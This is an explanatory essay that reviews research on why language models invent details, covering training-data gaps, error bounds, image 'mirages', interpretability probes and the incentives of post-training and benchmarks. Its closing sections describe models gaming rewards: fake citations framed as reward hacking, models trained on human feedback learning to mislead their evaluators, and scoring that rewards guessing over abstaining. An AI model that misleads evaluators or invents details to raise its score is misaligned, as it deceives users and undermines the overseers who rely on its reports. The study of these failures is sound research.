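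An arbitrary value can still be predictable. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the most repetitive models used their favourite character names 30 to 75 times in a set of 200 stories. The users had asked for fiction, so the names aren't embellishments, but they show that a model may keep making the same choice when it is free to make others.

The reporters in the example knew the amounts because they had asked the organisers. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that the people who wrote the training text relied partly on information the model can't access. In the paper's example, a model has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". When a person writes that name, it is good evidence that Maxwell is the author. The model learned to predict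 text written by people, so it may treat its own guess as the same kind of evidence and build on it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) had described such errors as delusions, in which a system mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task.

If this is right, pretraining leads a model to fill gaps and to lose track of having filled them. But Douglas and colleagues demonstrated the problem with small models playing simple games, not with language models. They also proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own output eventually removes these delusions. Post-training often includes something similar, which may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that a false claim by GPT-4o made its later claims little more likely to be false.

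Collections of summaries provide more direct evidence that training text contains details a model can't find in its input. The BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues studied uses each article's introductory sentence as the example summary. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that they found something unfaithful to the article in 76.9% of these examples, so a model that learns from them learns to add details. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this mismatch between summary and article as a cause of unsupported claims.

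Hospital records have the same problem. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) found that relatively few of the doctors' summaries were fully supported by the available notes. The notes didn't cover time outside intensive care, but that doesn't seem to explain the unsupported details, since patients who spent more days elsewhere didn't have more of them in their summaries.

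### Facts that appear only once

Even if every training text were true and complete, a model would still produce some false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a minimum rate by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. In this *Is-It-Valid* task, half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that:

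err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here *err* is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, *err_iiv* is the share of statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors must therefore write errors.

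Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern connects a person to their birth date. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

For such arbitrary facts, the minimum depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If this is 20% for birthdays, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people not yet mentioned, according to a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model will make such statements about as often as they appear in the source, but it has to guess the dates and will get nearly all of them wrong.

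Write *sr* for the singleton rate, *m* for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *N* for the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is about 18% if δ is zero. This minimum applies only to calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't match the distribution of its training text.

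Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts seen only once in training relates to false output. They began with very simple models that learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and predicted each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. False output also tended to rise with this share in language models that they trained further on biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made models less calibrated and reduced false output by up to 40%, consistent with the theory.

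The theory explains false facts better than unrequested ones. It assumes that for each question, the training text contains an answer with some fixed probability and otherwise contains "I don't know". It calculates how often a model's answers will be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the model gives an answer. In the charity-run example, the 95% comes from the genre, and the theory only helps predict whether the amount will be right. The theory also counts any true detail as valid, so the Saturday in Ana's note, which was right by luck, wouldn't be an error.

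The bound is also weak for details with few possible values. For a day of the week, only six answers are wrong, so the term 2/*m* subtracts a third, and a singleton rate of 20% would put the minimum error rate below zero. The proof also treats every possible answer as equally likely in advance, but people move house more often on Saturdays than on Tuesdays. Kalai and colleagues separately explain that guessing survives post-training because of the way tests score answers.

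### Descriptions of images that nobody attached

Models can fill much larger gaps than a missing date. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested models that accept images by asking them 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to number plates. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call a model's description of an image it never received a *mirage*.

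The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When three models were asked about an object in the sky, their answers were Saturn, Mars and the Moon. As with the charity run, the request determined the kind of detail that appeared but not the particular detail.

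The 60% rate may be too high. GPT-5 judged the answers only on whether each one mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Any other answer counted as a mirage, even if it described nothing visual. The tested models also date from 2025, so the rate may not apply to newer ones such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than "normal" when asked for a diagnosis from medical images it hadn't received. Asadi and colleagues asked it 200 times for each of five kinds of image, such as a brain scan or a photograph of a mole. The diseases included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack, though "normal" was among the most common single results. The researchers asked for a final diagnosis and falsely stated in the prompt that there was one attachment, so these results don't show how often the model would make such diagnoses after an ordinary failed upload.

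Across six standard tests, four models kept a surprisingly high 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. On three of the tests, the researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, and its accuracy fell on all three. One of these tests covers 30 subjects. When told to guess, GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of them, better in five and equally well in two.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that a model works differently when it behaves as though it has an image, and uses patterns in the question that it doesn't use when guessing openly. That is plausible, but they made this comparison in only one model, and when they told it to guess, they also told it to write out its reasons, which could have affected the result. They don't identify what happens inside the model, which *Mirage Probes* (2026) investigates.

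They distinguish mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds unsupported details to a real input or task. For example, the model might describe a dent that isn't in a user's photo of a hired van. In a mirage, the user attaches no photo and the model describes the van anyway, so everything it says about the van depends on an image it invented. The description can still be correct if, say, the model calls the van white, because many hired vans are white.

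Both are embellishments when the model states the details as fact. The boundary is less clear for text. If a clinical note records a physical examination after a telephone call, the consultation was real but the whole examination is invented. The distinction still helps with prevention, because software can easily check whether a message has an attachment but not whether a house move involved a piano.

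### How a model could fill in a missing image

*Imputation* means filling in a missing input with a likely value and continuing as if someone had supplied it. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that this is how mirages arise. Let *Q* be a question, *V* the image it is about and *A* the answer. Their argument, published in October 2026, runs as follows:

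1. Training minimises the average of −ln p(A | Q, V). The lowest possible value is H(A | Q, V), the *entropy* of the answer, or how uncertain it remains once the question and the image are known.
2. A model that ignores the image can't do better than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known.
3. Ignoring the image therefore costs H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q). This is the information that the image provides about the answer beyond what the question already provides.
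4. Every training example includes the image that its question is about. The loss therefore doesn't depend on p(A | Q, ∅), the model's answers when the image is missing (∅).
5. Suppose the model deals with a missing image by averaging over the images that its training makes likely for the question, with probabilities p̂(v | q). Then p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv.
6. If one image, v*, is far more likely than the others, this is approximately p(a | q, v*). The model answers as if it had seen v*.

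The increase in loss in step 3 can be small. For yes-or-no questions that the image always settles, ignoring the images adds only 0.2 to the average loss if 95% of the answers are "yes", compared with 0.69 if "yes" and "no" are equally common.

Invented numbers can illustrate the average in step 5. Suppose 70% of the chest X-rays that a model associates with a question show disease, and the model would report disease for 90% of those and 10% of the healthy ones. Without an image, it would report disease with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lean towards disease to this kind of average, since images tend to enter collections because they show something noteworthy. The same step could explain the high accuracy without images. If the model's p̂ matches the real distribution of images, its average equals p(a | q), the best prediction possible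 from the question alone.

Step 5 is an assumption. Steps 1 to 4 follow from the definitions and the training data, given a model flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities. But if the loss doesn't depend on the answers to missing images, a model could refuse to answer without increasing its loss, and the proof doesn't show that it averages instead. Step 6 also assumes that one image dominates. That seems wrong for some questions, since one setting of Gemini 3 Pro described a nonexistent newspaper as Spanish and another described the same newspaper as Chinese.

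As Ahmed and colleagues point out, steps 1 to 3 show only that the loss can't rule out a model that ignores images, not that training produces one. A model could make full use of every image it receives and still invent one when it receives none, so most of the explanation depends on steps 4 and 5.

There is good evidence that questions often give away their answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions. But how much the image helps varies widely. Across the ten kinds of material that Ahmed and colleagues used, it raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. They also report that 46% of the questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. This is weak evidence, because the figure for multiple-choice questions was 61%,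 and five models guessing at random would have reached about 70%.

Ahmed and colleagues tested step 4 by further training the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions that all came with the right image. Its rate of mirages on blank and unrelated images rose from 45% to 96%. Adding such images to the training data, with refusals as the correct answers, sharply reduced the rate. A model's response to missing images therefore depends heavily on whether its training included such cases.

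This doesn't confirm that the model averages over likely images, because the training examples may have taught it to answer every question directly. Telling the original model to answer directly, without extra training, raised its rate to 90%. A direct test of step 5 would compare the images a model invents with those in its training data.

### From missing images to missing facts

For ordinary text, the argument changes at step 4. Training examples for images always include the image, but pretraining text constantly omits facts that its author knew. The loss therefore does depend on what the model writes when information is missing, and the correct continuation is usually the author's detail. Let *c* be the text so far, *x* a possible continuation and *u* the facts that only the author knew. By the rules of probability:

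p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, u) p(u | c)

The sum covers all the possible facts, and the loss is lowest when the model's predictions equal p(x | c), so a model that fits its training text well will behave as if it averaged over those facts. Ahmed and colleagues have to assume this averaging for images, but for text it follows from the training objective. In Ana's case, the model averages over the house moves that people write thank-you notes about, some of which involve pianos. The formula describes only the model's output, so the model need not represent any particular move internally. The formula applies to pretraining, and later training can change the result.

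*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows how later training can teach a model to fill gaps. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for subjects the model already knew, but were half B and half C for subjects it didn't. On new questions, the less the model knew, the closer its answers came to that second split. It had learned a "blind guess" that suited the unfamiliar examples as a group. When the researchers used trivia questions and labelled the unfamiliar ones "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply to new questions it couldn't answer.

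This supports the idea that a model fills a gap with whatever filled similar gaps in its training, including an admission of ignorance. But the blind guess is simpler than imputation because it is the same for every unfamiliar question, while an imputed detail should suit the particular request.

A contract clause without its definitions is a closer parallel to a missing image, because contracts often give ordinary words a special meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests how models read such clauses. On a set of artificial questions, 41% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors recurred in all ten of its answers to the same question. Taking the majority answer still left 65% of its errors on common words that the text had redefined. This is probably because a common word has one dominant meaning, so the model keeps making the same guess, as in step 6. For a number plate, no guess is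 much more likely than the others, so repeating the question may reveal that the model invented its answer.

Missing information doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) discusses a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk" because that is the usual advice for short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, each containing the information needed to answer it, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model.

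Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a similar average over possible readings of a request. They prove that a common but wrong reading can outweigh a rarer correct one. But the proof assumes that the rest of the request doesn't change the relative weight of the two readings, which is close to assuming the result. Their experiments are better evidence, showing that a pattern common in training can override supplied material.

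## What happens inside the network when a detail is invented?

Researchers study how a network invents details by recording and altering its internal activity as it answers. Most of their experiments use short factual questions, such as which sport a person plays or who makes a certain medicine, where the user asks for the detail that the model invents. These experiments are therefore better evidence about why a model answers when it should decline than about why it adds details nobody requested, such as a piano in a thank-you note.

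### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a few dozen layers. In each layer, *attention* brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and *feedforward* units, also called neurons, then transform it. Researchers study the resulting activations with three main tools:

- A *probe* is a simple classifier that they train to read a property from the activations, such as whether an answer is false.
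- A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active *features* out of many thousands. A feature often matches something people can name, such as sport.
- *Steering* means adding or removing a pattern in the activations, as Lindsey did with "bread".

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Steering shows that a pattern can change the output, although a pattern that works at an unusual strength may do little at its normal strength. Papers don't always distinguish between these two kinds of evidence. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls its detector for Gemma 2 9B "causal", but the detector reads features and estimates how much each one favours the wrong word, without changing any of them.

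A common measure of a detector is its *AUROC*, or AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises the subject of a question. They tested two Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

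Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The same features separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of subject, and the ones that did this best were in the middle layers.

To see whether these features affected behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time, and also made it refuse a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could produce the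 unknown-name pattern reduced refusals much more.

This is good evidence that the model uses the unknown-name signal when deciding whether to answer. The added patterns were about twice as large as the model's normal activations, so the results don't show how much the signal matters at its usual strength. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, before post-training, yet they affected whether the chat model refused to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to the new behaviour of declining to answer. The signal also affects recall. Some attention units in later layers normally fetch facts from the tokens of a name, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to those tokens, even for names the model knew.

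Another feature, in an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, may be more relevant to missing details. It responds to text about things nobody has disclosed, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". Ferrando and colleagues measured this feature just before the model answered, excluding questions the model refused. The feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This result is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model had some information that an answer was doubtful and gave it anyway.

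### A refusal that familiarity switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a substitute for its feedforward layers that was easier to interpret, with 30 million features, and used it to map which features contributed to a given word. They then tested parts of the map by changing features in the original model.

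When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it apologised and said it had no record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names make them stronger.
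2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
3. The model then gives the answer that its other features favour. For Jordan, that is basketball.

Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The second step can go wrong because the model can recognise a person without knowing a particular fact about them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Suppressing these features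 strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

A familiar name can therefore switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact it needs. The model's other knowledge still shapes its guess, which is why it named a paper from Karpathy's field. This supports the idea that models fill gaps by default, and that post-training adds a refusal mechanism that familiarity can turn off by mistake.

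Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete. They had to change features by much more than their normal range. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the question about Jordan wasn't enough to cause a refusal, although the account suggests it should be. They also chose their examples from their successes, and say their maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

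The map is also hard to apply to Ana's note because it explains the first word of an apology, when the model starts either to refuse or to answer. The request for a note gives the model no reason to refuse, so it is right to start writing, and it is already several sentences in when it gets to the piano. A similar check might operate before each new detail, but these experiments don't test for one.

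### Neurons linked to compliance

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, propose that models invent answers because they are too ready to give users what they ask for. They looked for individual neurons that predict false answers in six open models. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron *j*, they measured its share of the layer's output while the model wrote the answer:

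contribution of *j* = ‖output due to *j* alone‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The researchers trained a classifier on these contributions with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, fewer than one in a thousand, are the *H-Neurons*. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built from the H-Neurons and from equal numbers of random neurons, on trivia and on questions about things that don't exist. The researchers balanced the trivia answers so that guessing would score 50%.

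| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-Neurons | Nonexistent things, random neurons | Nonexistent things, H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 78% | 81% | 91% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 61% | 81% | 57% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 77% | 57% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 84% | 58% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 70% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 83% | 70% | 97% |

The classifiers transferred well to questions about nonexistent things in five models but failed in Llama 3.1 8B. The high scores may be partly due to an easier task. The only good answer to a question about a made-up medicine is "I don't know it," so the classifier could succeed by distinguishing refusals from answers.

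Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (one model described the feathers of cats), to give up a correct answer when a user doubted it, and to follow harmful instructions. Compliance rose by about 3 percentage points for each increase of 1 in the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones, though it sometimes fell as the factor increased.

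This intervention supports a link between false answers and compliance, but one of the four tests gives some evidence against extending that link to invented detail. The test gives a model a passage containing a false claim, for instance about Marie Curie, and counts an answer as compliant if it follows the passage. Strengthening the H-Neurons increased such answers, so it made the models more faithful to what they were given. If the same neurons also caused models to add things to the supplied material, we might expect strengthening them to make the models less faithful to it.

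Compliance explains invented details more naturally when no honest answer would satisfy the request, as with Usman's required fields or questions about nonexistent software. But a model can fully comply with the request for Ana's note without mentioning a piano.

The claim that the H-Neurons originate in pretraining rests on two observations. Classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted false answers in the matching base models, which is good evidence that the signal exists before post-training. Post-training also changed these neurons less than most others, but this is weaker evidence. On a scale where 0.5 would be typical, their average rank for stability was 0.97 in Mistral Small but only somewhat above 0.58 in some other models. Post-training could also change what activates a neuron without changing the neuron much. Neither observation shows that compliance itself comes from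 pretraining.

### A re-examination of the H-Neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection worked again, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

They found little evidence that these particular neurons are special. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps. Repeating the search on resampled data produced only moderately similar sets, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

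Cavus and colleagues also report that switching off the selected neurons had a statistically significant effect as a group. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. They conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons from the same layers, for which they give figures of 48.2% and 50.4%. But if those figures are accuracies with the random neurons switched off, switching off random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the drop from the selected neurons, and raised MedGemma's by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from the selected neurons.

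The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because switching off neurons that cause false answers might be expected to raise accuracy. The scoring counts "I don't know" as wrong and could therefore hide an improvement, since a model that became more cautious would lose accuracy while inventing less. Cavus and colleagues didn't test acceptance of false premises, and they note that general damage to the model could explain the drop. Their results are strong evidence that many neurons share the signal, but they provide little evidence about whether the signal drives compliance.

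### Copied from the context or recalled?

If the activations show whether a model is copying a word or recalling it, they might also reveal a detail that was neither copied nor recalled. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell copying from recall in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages to complete. When a model already knew a name, they removed it from the passage so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left it in so the model had to copy it.

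The best probes reached 0.96 on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the words of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so most of the signal came from the activations. But the recalled names were all familiar to the model and the copied names were all unfamiliar, so the probes could have detected familiarity, much like the features that Ferrando and colleagues found. The probes also reached 92% to 99% accuracy on two other sets of questions and worked when the context contradicted what the model had learned, which makes it less likely that familiarity explains everything.

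Their classifier has only two labels, copied and recalled. It would probably label an invented name "recalled", because the name doesn't appear in the context. That would distinguish Ana's piano from her help with the move, as a simple word search also could, but not from a fact the model knows.

*LLM Microscope* (2025) estimates how much learned knowledge a model uses by measuring how far the feedforward layers shift its prediction of the next word. This measure has the same difficulty, because knowledge of what thank-you notes usually mention may shift the prediction as much as knowledge of a specific fact.

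Attention provides another possible signal. Hajji and colleagues reason that a model is more likely to be inventing when it pays little attention to the input. They tested this on six open models, partly with passages that don't contain the answer to the question. One version of their method computes a confidence *c* for each token *t*:

c(t) = α·p(t) + (1 − α)·a(t)·c(t − 1)

Here *p* is the token's probability, *a* is its average attention to the input, and α sets the balance between them. A token scores low if it was improbable, or if it follows doubtful tokens and attends little to the input. This score was better at detecting answers that go beyond the context than sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, but sampling was better at detecting gaps in learned knowledge.

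These measures can't show why a model chooses one source over another. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested that in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* by intervening on the wording of a claim. They told models either that grass "is definitely purple" or that it is purple according to an "unverified rumor", then asked for its colour. Qwen2.5 7B followed the claim about 90% of the time when it was worded as definite and 14% when it was worded as a rumor.

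They located a pattern that distinguishes the two wordings, using prompts in which the claim was true and so didn't conflict with what the model knew. Adding three or four times this pattern could almost reverse the model's choices. The more informative test used only strengths that occur naturally. They took the amount of the pattern in one prompt and put it into the matching prompt with the other wording, in eight layers. Let *p*_H and *p*_L be the rates of following the claim with the confident and doubtful wordings, and let arrows mark the rates after a swap:

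gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

The result was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for OLMo 2 7B, while swapping random patterns had almost no effect. The formula adds the effects of both swaps, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. On average, each swap moved the models only 15% to 34% of the way to the other behaviour. This is still some of the best evidence that a model uses such a signal at its natural strength, but most of the mechanism must lie outside that signal.

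Shih and colleagues also show why a probe alone isn't enough to show what affects a model's answers. In questions about countries and US states, a pattern learned from one subject identified the wording of prompts about the other almost perfectly, yet changing it in a single layer barely affected the answers. Comparing this with the colour swaps isn't entirely fair, because those covered eight layers and were much weaker when limited to one.

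In all of these experiments, an answer is available in either the context or the model's learned knowledge. The day in Ana's note is in neither, so the model has no correct source to draw on.

### Two possible routes to a mirage

A model that describes a missing image might represent an image internally, as in the imputation argument, or it might go straight from the wording of the question to a likely answer. *Mirage Probes* proposes that both happen, and calls the first *spurious images* and the second *textual biases*.

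The researchers studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, on questions about radiology images and on two sets of expert-level exam questions. They asked each question with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the one given with the image *mirage-like*, reasoning that the model had probably not used the image. If, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer, they labelled the answer it gave with the image genuine. They then trained probes on the activations from the runs with images, using reworded versions of the same question that received different labels.

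Simple probes on the model's main activations were up to 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier using only the words of the answers generally did worse, though in one case the two scores were nearly equal, at 67% and 68%. Accuracy rose as high as 97% when the probes used the difference between activations with and without the image. But the label depends on what the model does without the image, so a probe that uses activations from that run may only be detecting whether the model declined to answer. These high scores are therefore weak evidence of a hidden mirage signal.

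The evidence for two routes comes from differences between the question sets. Probes trained on the matched pairs usually did best on radiology. On those questions, Ovis was less likely on average to give the right answer when it read the question than when the prompt only asked "What is the answer?", so it could hardly have relied on clues in the wording. On the exam questions, the wording made the right answer more likely. The researchers infer that mirages in radiology mostly involve an imagined image, while those in the exams mix both routes, which makes them harder for one probe to detect.

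This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. If two routes were interfering, separating the exam questions that seemed to need an image from those that didn't should have helped the probes, and it didn't. The researchers suggest this may be because people and models differ in which questions need an image. They also call the two routes a hypothesis and their evidence correlational, because they didn't change the activations to see whether a mirage disappeared. A more direct test would look for the content of the imagined image, such as the colour of a van that the model later describes.

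### Flagging invented names as they appear

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, studied the setting closest to an ordinary long answer. They trained probes to score each token as a model writes and flag invented names, dates and citations. The prompts included questions about scientific topics, famous people and court cases. To label the training data, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name or date in the answers and marked it as supported or not.

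On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a second probe, trained together with small additions to the model, reached 0.90. *Semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. When set to wrongly flag 10% of supported items, the second probe caught 72% of the unsupported ones.

The probe may not be accurate enough for practical use. If an answer contained 100 names and dates, 10 of them invented, the probe would flag about seven of the invented ones and nine of the real ones. In a test on short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop the model whenever a score was too high. Stopping it often enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones. A developer could also use the scores as a reward in training.

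The labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling errors.

The labels are a bigger problem for invented detail, because they record whether the web supports a detail, not where the model got it. Details that a search couldn't settle count as invented, so the probe may partly learn to recognise claims that are hard to check. The prompts for the long answers also asked for "as many specific details and examples as possible", which pushed the model towards specifics in a way that someone writing to Ana would not have intended.

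A probe trained on one model could also detect invented details in text written by another, with an AUC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. The reading model didn't invent those details, so its activations can't contain a record of inventing them. The probe must rely largely on how well a detail fits the information stored in the reading model. For a private event like Ana's house move, the model has no information that would make the piano look wrong.

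## Does training on human preferences reward invented detail?

Models often have some internal sign that an answer is doubtful and give the answer anyway. Post-training could explain this if it rewards a specific answer more than an honest gap. The usual version of this argument has four steps:

1. People who rate answers prefer the ones that look complete and well sourced.
2. They seldom check the details.
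3. The reward model learns from their ratings, so it gives high scores to answers that look this way, whether or not the details are real.
4. Post-training adjusts the main model to produce such answers. When the model has no real details, invented ones score just as well.

A rater comparing two versions of Ana's thank-you note can't know whether there was a piano, and may prefer the version that mentions one because it sounds more personal.

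Yaniv and Foster found that people often favour precision over accuracy, which supports the first step, but they didn't study people who rate chatbots. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) assumes that raters like answers that look sourced and rarely check them, but doesn't measure either.

Naboulsi built a simple stand-in for a reward model. It scored answers on four surface features, including the number of citations and whether they were properly formatted, but not on whether the cited works existed. When it compared answers from the same model before and after post-training, it favoured the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, it favoured neither in 856 of 904 pairs. It therefore rewarded the number of citations, not how convincing they looked. However, the stand-in seems to have learned from which kind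 of model wrote each answer, not from human ratings. The result shows that a scorer that counts citations would favour post-trained models, but it doesn't show that real reward models count citations.

Earlier work supports the last step. As Naboulsi notes, Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained with human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them, although nobody had trained them to.

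Human feedback has also made models more truthful in some ways. Kalai and colleagues point out that it reduced how often models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is compatible with the incentive argument, which predicts improvement only where raters notice the error. Many raters will recognise a conspiracy theory, but few will look up a plausible page number.

### What a guess earns on a test

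Developers also compare models by their test scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess is better for the score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The other gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented material.

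A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs *L* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns on average:

p − (1 − p)L

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and not answering earns 0, then an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p* − L(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct scores −0.8 on average, and answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

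Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column of the table shows their figures with a penalty of 1 point per error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

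A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

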